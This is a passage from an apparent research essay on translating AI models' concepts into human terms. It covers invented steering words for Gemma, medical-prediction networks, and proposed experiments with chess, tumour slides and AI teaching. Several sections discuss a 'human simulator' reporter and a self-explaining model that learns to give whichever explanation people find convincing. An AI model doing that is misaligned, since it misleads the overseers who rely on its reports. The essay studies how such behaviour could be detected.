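| Intended answers | Invented word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
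| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model described most of the words well, although nobody had trained it to describe them. But its description missed most of the concept in the third row, which a person could state in a few words. So a concept may be simple even when a model cannot explain it.

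The 86% in the second row raises a different problem, because one of the model's synonyms works on models but would mislead a person. The synonym was "lack", which the model gave for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team calls this a "machine-only synonym". Glyph's labels for medical scans could have the same fault, since a language model both wrote and tested them, so doctors should repeat that test themselves.

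In all these cases, the researchers chose the concept and already knew what it meant. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues made a small attempt at the reverse by training a word to stand for answers that Gemma itself rated highly. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma produced effusive prose that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it produced answers that averaged 3.2, including a refusal to give a recipe. People can learn something about the model's standards from this, but they still describe those standards with existing words such as "effusive".

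An invented word lets people refer to a concept, but it passes the test of a name only once someone can recognise the concept without the model. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it.

Research on concepts that have no human counterpart is still sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, concludes that most of the field looks for concepts people can readily understand. *Concept frustration* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a machine's concept may change how our familiar concepts relate to each other, as well as add to them, much as learning what a mammal is separates whales from fish. If so, labeling each feature separately could leave out the most important part.

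### How far the analogy holds

The medical predictors differ from the systems that worry alignment researchers in several ways, and some of the differences favour the optimists.

The medical problem is easier because the label is known. If someone proposes that a slurred heartbeat signals danger, researchers can check by counting deaths. If a reporter indicates that the diamond is safe, nobody may be able to check. Successes in medicine are therefore weak support for optimism about translating the concepts of more capable AI. The failures are more worrying than they first seem, because people failed even when they knew the outcomes.

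Differences in size and scope mostly suggest that a more capable AI's concepts would be easier to translate than the retinal network's. Training a network only to predict sex does not push it to organise what it learns into general concepts, and the network cannot answer questions. Hubinger reported in 2019 that Olah expected models to be hardest to understand at an intermediate stage, when their concepts are still confused, then to become clearer as they approach human ability and more alien beyond it. Nobody has established that pattern. But if it is right, the retinal network could be hard to understand because its concepts are too crude, and we could infer little from that about a model with a broad understanding of the world.

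A broader model can also help with the translation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a person one of its concepts through conversation, with examples and quizzes. The medical networks cannot do this, so researchers have had to do all the translation themselves.

That advantage brings a risk the medical networks don't have. Training does not reward a retinal network for how people interpret it, so its features may be obscure, but they are not shaped by what people want to hear. A model that explains itself has usually been trained on people's approval of its answers, and may learn to give whichever explanation people find convincing, as the human simulator does. Success with medical networks is therefore less reassuring, because researchers studying them have never had to deal with explanations shaped by human approval.

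Many of the medical features may also be unnamed because people cannot see them. People may be unable to see how thick a retinal layer is, for example, but they understand thickness. This weakens the pessimists' case, which needs examples of ideas that people cannot grasp. The optimists' case is also weak, because most of the successes so far, such as "well-groomed" or "slurred", attached existing words to patterns people could already see and did not require translating a foreign concept.

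A partial explanation is also more useful to science than to safety. A cardiologist can learn something from a feature that accounts for a quarter of a network's advantage. For someone checking a plan for the vault, even 90% is not enough, because the tampering may be in the unexplained part.

### Experiments that would tell us more

Modest changes could make the chess study much more informative. Some grandmasters would study puzzles from one concept, while others would study equally surprising AlphaZero puzzles from unrelated concepts. If only the first group improved on new puzzles from that concept, they would have learned more than a general preference for surprising moves. A successful learner could then write an explanation of the concept for a player who had seen no examples. If that player also improved, the learner would have succeeded in putting the concept into words.

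Tumour slides could test whether a reporter is truthful when people are wrong, which chess cannot. Researchers would start with a foundation model trained on both slides and pathologists' reports, so that it had information about the tissue and about what pathologists tend to write. They would train a reporter to answer whether a tumour has microsatellite instability (MSI), a DNA repair defect that sequencing can confirm, using only slides that pathologists had judged confidently and correctly. They would then test it on slides that pathologists had judged confidently but wrongly, where a direct translator would agree with the sequencing and a human simulator would agree with the pathologists.

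A wrong answer could also mean that the model's internal numbers contain no sign of MSI in those tumours. To check, researchers would train a second reporter on sequencing results from other misjudged slides. If the second reporter succeeded where the first repeated the pathologists' errors, the numbers did contain the information, and training on easy cases had failed to teach the first reporter to extract it. It would be encouraging if the first reporter also agreed with the sequencing, but a slide model has far less capacity to imitate a person than the systems Christiano and colleagues have in mind.

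Researchers could study the effect of an audience by training two versions of a language model to teach people the same concept. They would reward one for how well its pupils recognised the concept in new examples, and the other for how highly its pupils rated the explanation. If the second model's pupils felt more confident but recognised the concept less often, rewarding approval would have made the translation worse. The researchers would need to know the concept in advance to score the pupils, so they should begin with concepts that can be checked, such as the slur in an electrocardiogram.
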